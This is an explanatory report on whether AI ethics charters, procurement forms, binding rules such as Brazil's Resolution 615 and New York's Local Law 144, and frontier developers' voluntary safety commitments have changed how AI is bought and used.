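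The board does not deserve credit for all six years of the delay. Motorola, Axon's closest competitor, also kept face matching of passers-by off its cameras, citing its own ethical principles. Large technology companies paused sales of facial recognition to police amid public pressure. Even without a board, Axon might well have waited a few years, though perhaps with less publicity and an easier return to the technology.

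The board had also partly allowed for the way the pause ended. Its main objection in 2019 was that the technology was "not currently reliable enough", and members planned to reconsider whether it could ever be justified once it improved. A company can follow such advice and still go ahead later. But by 2025 the board no longer existed, and Axon itself judged whether the technology had improved enough.

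## Did the rules for buying AI change?

An ethics board can only advise, but a hospital or police force that buys AI can refuse to pay for it. Writing a charter's principle into a contract therefore gives it consequences it would otherwise lack. New Zealand agencies had begun to ask suppliers harder questions, and courts can attach the Council of Europe's form to a tender. Public buyers in England, the United States and the EU have also written shared forms and contract clauses. The paperwork has clearly changed, but there is much less evidence that buyers check what suppliers write in it.

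### One purchase, step by step

Eastmoor, the invented hospital, wants to buy the sepsis alert. It has five chances to turn a principle into a demand:

1. Specification. Eastmoor writes down the problem and what would count as solving it. It decides that the alert must catch at least 70% of sepsis cases.
2. Tender. Suppliers send in bids. Eastmoor asks each one how it defines sepsis and how well the alert works for different ethnic groups, and rejects any bid that leaves these questions blank.
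3. Contract. The winning supplier's answers become promises. Eastmoor also gets the right to test the software, to hear about updates in advance and to hold back payment until the alert passes.
4. Acceptance test. The alert runs silently for three months, in which about 50 patients develop sepsis. It has to catch 35 of them.
5. Renewal. Eastmoor repeats the test on the current version and can leave if the results have got worse.

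Luck plays some part in a test this small. An alert that really catches 80% of cases would fail about 3 times in 100, and one that catches only 60% would pass about 10 times in 100. Eastmoor might accept those odds for overall accuracy, but the test is far too small to detect bias. Eastmoor therefore still has to get the supplier's own results by group at the tender.

Lawyers and managers can write the specification and the contract. The acceptance test also requires patient data, analysts and a supplier willing to wait for payment, so it is probably the step a busy hospital is most likely to skip.

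### The NHS form

The NHS has turned some of its expectations into a standard form, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). techUK's *NHSX launches Digital Technology Assessment Criteria* reports that NHSX, then the health service's digital unit, launched the form in February 2021 after consulting more than 800 people and organisations about a trial version. The government had replaced the NHS code with its good-practice guide a month earlier.

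The form is related to the code, but not closely. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells suppliers to follow the guide's advice on interoperability, usability and accessibility, and its link to the guide still has the old code's name in the web address. The form covers five areas:

- clinical safety;
- data protection;
- technical security;
- interoperability, meaning how well the product exchanges data with other systems;
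- usability and accessibility.

The form therefore has a place for the code's principles on security and open standards, but no separate section for those on fairness, the limits of an algorithm or evidence of effectiveness.

The same page calls the form "not legally required" but "an essential activity", and in practice it is close to mandatory. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells health and care organisations to ask for the form when they acquire a digital health product, even for a trial, and many of the standards behind it have legal force. McCarron's *New NHS Digital Technology Assessment Criteria*, a law firm's briefing for suppliers, describes the form as a widely used baseline in NHS purchasing. A supplier that refused to fill it in would probably struggle to sell to the NHS.

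The five areas don't treat AI differently from other software. An AI tool that helps doctors make decisions is assessed with the same form as an exercise-tracking app. Medical devices also need separate approval and a second questionnaire, and NHS England mentions further requirements for software that listens to consultations. A product could still plausibly satisfy all five areas while missing more illness in Black patients than in white patients, unless the hospital's clinical safety officer thought to ask about this.

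Indirect evidence suggests that hospitals have used the form unevenly. When NHS England revised it in February 2026, it told buyers not to create their own versions, because these cause delays, and told manufacturers not to delete questions or send in incomplete forms, probably because some had been doing so. The chest-scan study found that each trust also had its own approval paperwork. NHS England acknowledges that some social care organisations aren't equipped to do the specialist checks.

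The revised form has 25% fewer questions, partly because officials removed overlaps with other paperwork. Checks may improve if staff spend the time they save reading the answers, but each buyer still has to read them. British ministers planned an approval mark for the original code in 2018. More than seven years later, NHS England endorses no certificate for the form that succeeded it, though it says it is exploring a certification scheme and a central store of completed forms. Its guidance gives no figures for how many organisations use the form or how many products fail.

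### A fact sheet for American cities

In 2023 the city of San José, California, asked AI companies about privacy and their use of data, but the companies were reluctant to answer. City staff found that other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November to work together, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. In March 2024 they published templates, including a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) also lists a model vendor agreement, so the coalition expected governments to need contract terms too.

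Reported adoption has been widespread. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that the coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and that over 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the sheet. They interviewed 19 vendors and officials and scored 39 completed sheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, though other vendors may have sent theirs straight to a buyer.

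The answers were best on intended use, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score for explaining a product's use and its limits. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten the middle and seven the top. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets included no performance results, although 18 of these named a way of measuring performance.

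Even an accuracy figure may not help a buyer much if the buyer doesn't know what was in the test. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If a permit office receives 100 applications and 90 are complete, a useless program that marks every application as complete is also 90% accurate. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset.

Vendors gave understandable reasons for being vague. Competitors can use public records laws to obtain documents that a company sends to an American government. Many vendors build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and can't find out what data it was trained on. The coalition posts completed sheets in a searchable public register, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Not every buyer wanted technical detail. One city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming".

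The GovAI Coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. Its early slides describe formal adoption by member agencies as optional. A vendor that gives a vague answer may therefore face no consequences unless a city has made the sheet a condition of the sale.

Kuehnert and colleagues took part in coalition meetings during their research, and they consider the sheet a good way to start a conversation with a vendor. One privacy specialist in a city government described a vendor who trusted the city enough to give an imperfect answer. The researchers write that this kind of exchange let the agency and the vendor improve the system together. This is the study's closest example of a vendor changing its product because of the sheet, but the researchers don't identify the system or the change. They also don't name any vendor that a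 government turned down because of its answers.

### The EU's model clauses

A contract clause should be stronger than an answer on a form, because a supplier that breaks it is in breach of contract. In September 2023, a network of EU public buyers backed by the European Commission published model clauses for AI. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page lists a full version for high-risk AI, a shorter one for other AI and a commentary on how to use them. The March 2025 update follows the wording of the AI Act.

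Public bodies can choose whether to use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The text opens with a disclaimer that it's a working document, that it isn't the Commission's official position and that whoever uses it carries full responsibility. It's unclear how many contracts contain the clauses.

The clauses also leave the hardest decisions to the buyer. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, points out that one annex is blank and another almost blank, and calls the guidance little more than a structured skeleton of things to think about. A buyer who copies a clause requiring adequate accuracy still has to decide what counts as adequate. Eastmoor's contract defined it as catching 35 cases out of 50.

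This criticism is fair, but a template may be unable to solve the problem, because the right figure for a sepsis alert would be wrong for software that transcribes court hearings. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would need significant investment. Until somebody funds one, buyers without technical staff will probably either leave the annexes vague or ask the supplier to fill them in.

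### What police forces buy

Police forces in England and Wales depend heavily on outside suppliers. According to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), 52% of the 70 AI tools in its study of criminal justice come from commercial vendors. The true share could be higher or lower. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues acknowledge in the project's interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), that many forces were not represented in their interviews and that they could only count tools somebody had published or told them about.

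In May 2026, William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, wrote to a government review about police forces buying technology they did not appear to him to fully understand. Biometric Update quotes his letter as saying that "several forces" had bought or were seeking to buy it without fully grasping its capabilities or the implications of using it.

Webster named no forces and relied on conversations from his first six months in office and on his earlier academic work. But his office also had a 2022 survey on public surveillance cameras. Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026) reports that the survey found no evidence that forces used the police's national decision-making model when buying equipment. Some might have used it without recording it. Webster planned to repeat the survey in the summer of 2026.

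Police have had detailed advice on buying AI since June 2025, when the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published new guidance. Its *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends a checklist based on the principles of the police chiefs' Covenant and gives examples of product features and test results that should count as red, orange or green flags. The guidance is the clearest way the Covenant could affect what forces buy.

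Much of the other advice is practical, such as starting with a clear statement of the problem, using short rolling contracts, and writing into the contract when the supplier's involvement ends and how it will hand over what it knows. The security questions come from a questionnaire that the Norfolk and Suffolk forces already used, so at least two forces were checking suppliers before the guidance existed.

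The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* also warns that the more ready-made a product is, the less a force can do to reduce bias that turns up later. Developing a tool jointly with a supplier gives the force more control but can take more time and money. The College's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) tells forces to retest tools regularly after purchase and to watch for supplier upgrades that could affect performance.

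None of this is compulsory. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) says the guidance introduces no new obligations, and The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police 'AI wild west'* (2026) notes that each chief constable decides independently what to buy. Webster wrote his letter eleven months after the guidance came out. Some of the purchases that worried him may predate it, so the letter doesn't prove that forces ignored the guidance.

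### What buyers check

| Text | What it produces | Who judges the content | What happens if the answers are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS form | A completed form and documents for each version of a product | Each NHS or care organisation | The buyer should not use the product; some of the standards are law anyway |
| GovAI fact sheet | Written answers to 23 questions | Each government | Nothing, unless the government makes the sheet a condition |
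| EU model clauses | Promises in a contract | Each buyer | The buyer can enforce them, if the annexes are specific enough |
| Police checklist | The force's own assessment, with red, orange and green flags | The force, ideally with an ethics committee | The force decides |

In every row, the organisation that wants the product also has to judge the answers. It may be short of time and have nobody who can read a technical document. A trade body's workshop in May 2026 found that buyers rarely ask for model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Wired-Gov reports that this is mainly because most purchasing staff don't know how to interpret them.

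Some purchases never reach the stage where a form or contract could help. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with city employees, reports that AI purchases often bypass the standard process, and that some skip competitive tender or contract negotiation. Some cities let staff buy software below a certain price with a government purchasing card, and employees in charge of AI governance sometimes didn't know what their colleagues were using. Other cities had closed this gap, one by requiring its IT department to review all software before purchase and another by reviewing even donated products.

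Large buyers have similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examines in depth 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Department of Defense. In some cases, companies had brought AI to an agency that had set no specific requirements for it. Without such requirements, a buyer has no specification to test the product against.

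### Are small buyers too weak?

A small court or rural hospital can't easily force a large software company to reveal its training data, and it may not know how to use the information if it gets it. *Procuring AI without understanding it* (Sanchez-Graells) quotes a finding by British regulators that buyers can lack the expertise to examine these systems, while vendors may limit what they tell them. Even San José, one of the largest cities in California, couldn't get clear answers on its own.

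The obvious remedy is to buy together, and the British government plans to do this for the police. Police Professional reports that a new National Police Service would take over buying shared equipment and IT, which 43 separate teams often do now. Ministers expect to save £350 million by dropping outdated purchasing methods. Webster supports central buying because he expects it to bring more careful checks before forces get powerful technology. *Police.AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, also argues for central buying, partly because of price.

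However, a central buyer's size helps only if the buyer uses it. The Home Office bought the national face-search software for every force, but was still running an old version when the bias came to light. A mistake by a central buyer also reaches all 43 forces at once. In the GovAI Coalition, by contrast, a vendor with a vague fact sheet can still sell to any of the more than 600 members that doesn't insist on better answers.

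A small buyer without a data scientist can still reject a blank answer, sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one, or ask another customer how the product performed. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experiences of buying AI, and under the police guidance, forces should ask national bodies what others have already tested.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. The US government's budget office had told agencies to share these lessons through a common online repository, but officials said they weren't ready because their policies didn't require them to collect the lessons. All four agencies agreed to change those policies.

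## Where principles became binding rules, did practice change more?

American agencies had not collected lessons from their AI purchases, partly because no policy required them to. Making principles compulsory is an obvious remedy, and several governments have tried it. Brazil wrote binding rules for its courts, Canada for its government departments, and New York City for private employers. The EU's AI Act covers both public bodies and companies.

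### Brazil: from "reconsider" to "must discontinue"

Brazil has the most direct link between a charter and a binding rule. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, cited the Council of Europe charter in Resolution 332 of August 2020. The resolution was written for case-management software, and large language models soon made it look dated. After a public hearing, the council replaced it with *Resolution No. 615/2025*, which applies to every court except the Supreme Federal Court, according to the legal commentary *Regulation of artificial intelligence in the brazilian Judiciary*.

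A Brazilian court that builds or buys an AI tool first rates it as high or low risk. It must publish the rating on Sinapses, the platform where the country's courts store, test and audit AI models, before other courts can get the tool through the judiciary's shared system. For a high-risk tool, the court must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, publish the findings, and then keep checking the tool for bias.

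Many of these steps cover the same ground as CEPEJ's 29-question form. The difference is in what follows from a bad answer.

| Situation | Council of Europe form | Brazilian resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Bias that the court can't get rid of | Advice to reconsider using the tool | The court must discontinue the tool and write a report |
| Software that predicts reoffending | Questions about the tool | Judges may not use it to justify decisions |
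| Results of the assessment | No step for publishing them | Published, if the tool is high-risk |
| A judge using a public chatbot | No occasion to fill in the form | Training, regular reports to the local oversight office and automatic logging |

The row on chatbots deals with the "shadow AI" that worried CEPEJ's advisory board. A Brazilian judge may pay for a private subscription if the court offers nothing suitable, but may not use it for high-risk purposes, or for confidential files without safeguards such as anonymising them. When AI helps to draft a ruling, the court's system must record that use. The judge decides whether to tell the parties, so a defendant may never find out that AI was involved.

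Each court still rates its own tools, as agencies do in New Zealand, but a national committee can change the rating, order an impact assessment or require an audit. Only judges, council staff and judicial training schools can vote on that committee, though lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats and may speak. If there are signs that a tool violates someone's rights, the bar association and prosecutors can read the impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit.

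Brazilian courts have many AI tools to which these rules could apply. The council's surveys, based on what courts reported, found 111 AI projects in 2022 and 140 in 2023, spread over 62 courts and other judicial bodies. These figures show that Resolution 332 did not discourage courts from using AI, but not whether any court altered or withdrew a tool because of it. The committee's annual report should be a better source, because the resolution requires it to review the tools that courts discontinued, discarded or had to give up during the year. Until such cases are public, there is clearer evidence of change in Brazil's rules than in the software its courts use.

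*Resolution No. 615/2025 of the Brazilian National Council of Justice*, a journal article, argues that the council's resolutions reach beyond software to steer how judges reason, and so strain the boundary between judicial independence and administrative guidance. Few people would make that criticism of CEPEJ's charter.

### Canada: how many assessments are missing?

Canada's directive allows a fairer comparison, because it asks much the same of federal departments as New Zealand's charter asks of its agencies. The government launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019, and every new automated decision system has had to comply since April 2020. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and release the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that sorts systems into four impact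 levels. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, the analyst's report on New Zealand, notes that the directive specifies which levels need peer review and which experts are qualified to do it. New Zealand's charter asks for peer review without those details.

By 2024, five years after the launch, Canadian departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 entries from 42 institutions. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in use.

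The counts of 18 assessments and 160 systems are not a fair basis for concluding that only about one system in nine has an assessment. They are more than a year apart, and the directive covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, and a tool that summarises a department's own documents needs no assessment.

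The 86% figure isn't enough to settle the question either. One "internal" tool helps officers review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers by highlighting the essential details. Staff use the tool, but an employer might well care what it leaves out. The department that runs the tool is the first to judge whether highlighting details counts as supporting a decision. If each entry in the register stated whether the directive applied and linked to the assessment, anyone could count the missing assessments.

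Das and colleagues write that the register's entries also rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a tool's output or spot its failures, and that many describe error-prone tasks without mentioning uncertainty. They call the result "visibility without contestability". The Canadian government has a partial defence, because it compiled this first version from existing records and calls it a "minimum viable product" in *Progress on AI in government*.

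Even so, Canada had 18 published assessments after five years, while New Zealand had none two years after its agencies got their own questionnaire. Canada has also reviewed its directive four times, most recently in 2025. The gap is modest and rests heavily on one department. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, nearly half of the Canadian assessments concern the immigration service. The same article reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that quality improved when agencies brought in legal and subject experts. This is decent evidence that the binding version changed how some departments work, but it doesn't show that anyone redesigned a system.

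### The American health-record rule

Eastmoor, the invented hospital, struggled to find out what data a sepsis alert had been trained on and how well it worked for different groups of patients. American regulators tried to solve this problem with a rule they finalized in December 2023. From January 2025, companies with federally certified electronic health records had to give their customers 31 facts about each predictive model they supplied, including how they trained it and tested it for fairness.

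Bias testing at American hospitals rose in 2024, before the duty took effect, so the rule could have caused the rise only if companies prepared early. They may have, since they had a year's notice.

Compliance is hard to measure because the information appears inside the software, where only customers can read it. In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, the federal health technology office proposed removing it as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. By then, hospitals had had little time to use the information.

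### New York: a law that few employers obeyed in public

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first attempts to make companies audit commercial AI for bias. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates has had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

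The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 50 of 200 women (25%). The ratio for women is 25 divided by 30, or 0.83. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool looks acceptable. But suppose another 40 applicants left the question about their sex blank, and the tool rejected all of them. The ratio would fall to 0.69 if they were all women, and the two groups would have equal rates if they were all men.

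Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined every audit they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data of this kind could often push tools below 0.8. The law would still let an employer use such a tool, because it requires an audit but sets no pass mark.

Few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits, but these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Their search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection of audits and some employers replaced old reports with new ones.

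The title of Wright and colleagues' paper refers to the law's main loophole. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one has to publish an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, has decided that its tool falls outside it or has no tool at all.

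Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A single violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a low ratio could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Employers with low ratios therefore had little reason to post them, which could also explain why 96% of the ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues read were above 0.8.

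Weak enforcement made things worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency in charge had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The agency relied on complaints to find offenders, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

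The law had one effect that may have been unintended. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, although the city had taken no enforcement action. This changed practice, but whether it helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

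Changes at the agency may soon provide a better test. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That would let its staff check how much weight a score has instead of relying on the employer's account. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's warning to clients, the agency also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If far more audits appear over the next year or two, lax enforcement was the bigger problem; otherwise, it was probably the definition.

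### The AI Act in courts and police stations

The EU has the strongest powers of these rule-makers, but so far it has used few of them on justice and policing. Its ban on certain AI practices took effect on 2 February 2025. CEPEJ's latest report on court AI describes one of the banned practices as "crime prediction systems", but the ban is narrower. The AI Act prohibits predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a particular person will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

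Most of the tools in the European record would probably escape the ban. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System forecast crime by place, not by person. OxRec, the Dutch probation score, combines criminal history with facts about a person's neighbourhood and income, and a probation officer gives the advice. Catalonia's RisCanvi score also informs decisions that people make. If the Act covers such scores, they are more likely to count as high-risk, so agencies that meet certain duties may use them.

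The ban had taken effect ten months before the Dutch police retired their system, so it is unlikely to be the reason they did. The upcoming high-risk duties may have mattered more, because meeting them would have required the police to fix a tool of doubtful value.

For courts, the high-risk category covers AI that helps a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Before using such a system, a court will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The category excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from rulings. Most of the tools in CEPEJ's 2024 pilot were purely administrative, but many of the 33 decision-support tools added to its register in 2025 could well face the full set of duties.

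The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to courts from mid-2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Meanwhile, courts are adopting language models for research and drafting before these duties take effect. CEPEJ advises courts to prepare anyway, since replacing a system that turns out not to comply would be costly.

### Do charters prepare the ground for law?

Brazil is the best evidence that charters are useful to bodies that can already act on them. The National Council of Justice had power over the courts but no ready-made rules for AI. Within two years of the Council of Europe's charter, it had written principles like the charter's into a binding text, and it spent the next five years finding out what that text lacked. The Dutch auditors did something similar when they turned the European Commission's voluntary guidelines into an audit framework.

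Canada's experience is a good reason to doubt that a charter is needed. Officials there spent a year on a white paper and began drafting the directive in October 2017, before any of the five sector charters existed. Along the way, they held workshops with departments, universities and companies, which gave them the practical discussion that people credit charters with providing. The process led to a binding policy.

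The opposite claim is that charters postpone law, because a government with a charter can say it has already acted. New Zealand fits this claim well. It launched its charter 16 months after Canada's binding directive, which it could have copied, and the charter is still voluntary six years later. In Britain, police chiefs endorsed the Covenant, but three years later the bill that would make parts of it binding had still not reached Parliament.

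But a charter delays a law only if the law would otherwise have come sooner, and there is little sign of that in either country. Some New Zealand agencies had already struggled with an earlier charter, so the realistic alternative may have been a weaker binding rule, or none. In Britain, the police had been searching their national database by face for nine years before the Covenant, and Parliament passed no specific law about it in that time.

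CEPEJ gave up its voluntary certificate in 2021 because the coming AI Act made it look unnecessary. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties. By the time they take effect, courts in the EU will have gone about six years with neither the certificate nor the law, and courts in Council of Europe countries outside the EU will still have neither.

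## Have frontier developers kept their voluntary commitments?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for courts, but the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. They cover frontier developers, the companies that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies had already made voluntary commitments. They gave joint pledges to governments, and many also published a frontier safety framework, a company's own policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.

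Some of these promises are easier to check than the principles for courts and hospitals. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and a promise to stop training a model under stated conditions is more specific than a promise to respect human autonomy.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

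1. test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. label AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. research the risks to society;
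8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it.

The companies meant to follow these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies met them. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

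The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple last with 13% (four indicators). Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The paper gives two averages for this topic, 17% and 23%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Labelling scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell them. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work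 with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

The study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that matched the commitments. They recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway, which the White House had not asked for.

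### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks contain if-then rules. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company tests each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers and better protection against theft of the model. Until 2026, the policy also required Anthropic to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

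OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

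A lot depends on what "sufficiently" means, and the company that wants to release the model decides that. The Council of Europe's form for courts has the same weakness.

### Who published one?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve companies had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

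Some of the six may no longer train models near the frontier, but Mistral and Z.ai still do, and neither had published a framework by June 2026.

The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the other ten. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The summit probably mattered more for companies such as Amazon, Cohere and G42, which adopted theirs later.

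Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies could do much better by copying each other, since one that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

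Companies lost most of their marks for vagueness. They wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would keep risk "acceptable", without giving specific criteria. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. These scores rate only what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there is no standard audit.

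### The 2026 grades

Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The evidence came mostly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul commitments | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed, framework published | C+ |
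| OpenAI | 83% | Signed, framework published | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | Signed, framework published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Signed, framework published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, no framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed, framework published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, no framework | F |

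The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. A panel of AI executives would presumably have given higher grades. The ranking is more convincing than the grades because Wang and colleagues, using a different method, ranked the four companies that appear in both studies in nearly the same order.

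Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in about half a year. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of the drop. More importantly, the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

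### Which promises changed?

| Company and revision | What loosened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The need to respond to changes at the frontier |
| xAI, August 2025 | It no longer commits to outside testing of its safeguards, and "would" became "may" in several places | None that was clear |
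| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | It may weigh the risk its model adds to that of rivals' models, and some thresholds lost their figures | None that was clear |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause on its own | A long public explanation |

Under its new clause, OpenAI would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision made it optional to test a model's ability to spread disinformation.

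Clauses that let a company relax its commitments when a rival does can lead companies to lower their standards in turn. Suppose two companies each promise to test for three months unless the other tests for less. If one cuts its testing to two months, the other may do the same without breaking its promise. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, since OpenAI would have to announce each step.

Anthropic's revision was the most important, because its promise to pause had been among the firmest in the industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. The company gave three main reasons for it:

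- Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
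- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Uncertain tests are a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company could treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic says it did with its safeguards. The third reason is better. A company that can't meet its own requirements must either stop while its rivals continue or quietly redefine the requirements until it passes, and Anthropic at least publicly rejected redefining them. Still, Anthropic kept the promise only until it could see that doing so might mean falling behind its rivals, much as Axon kept its pledge on face matching until it thought the technology was ready.

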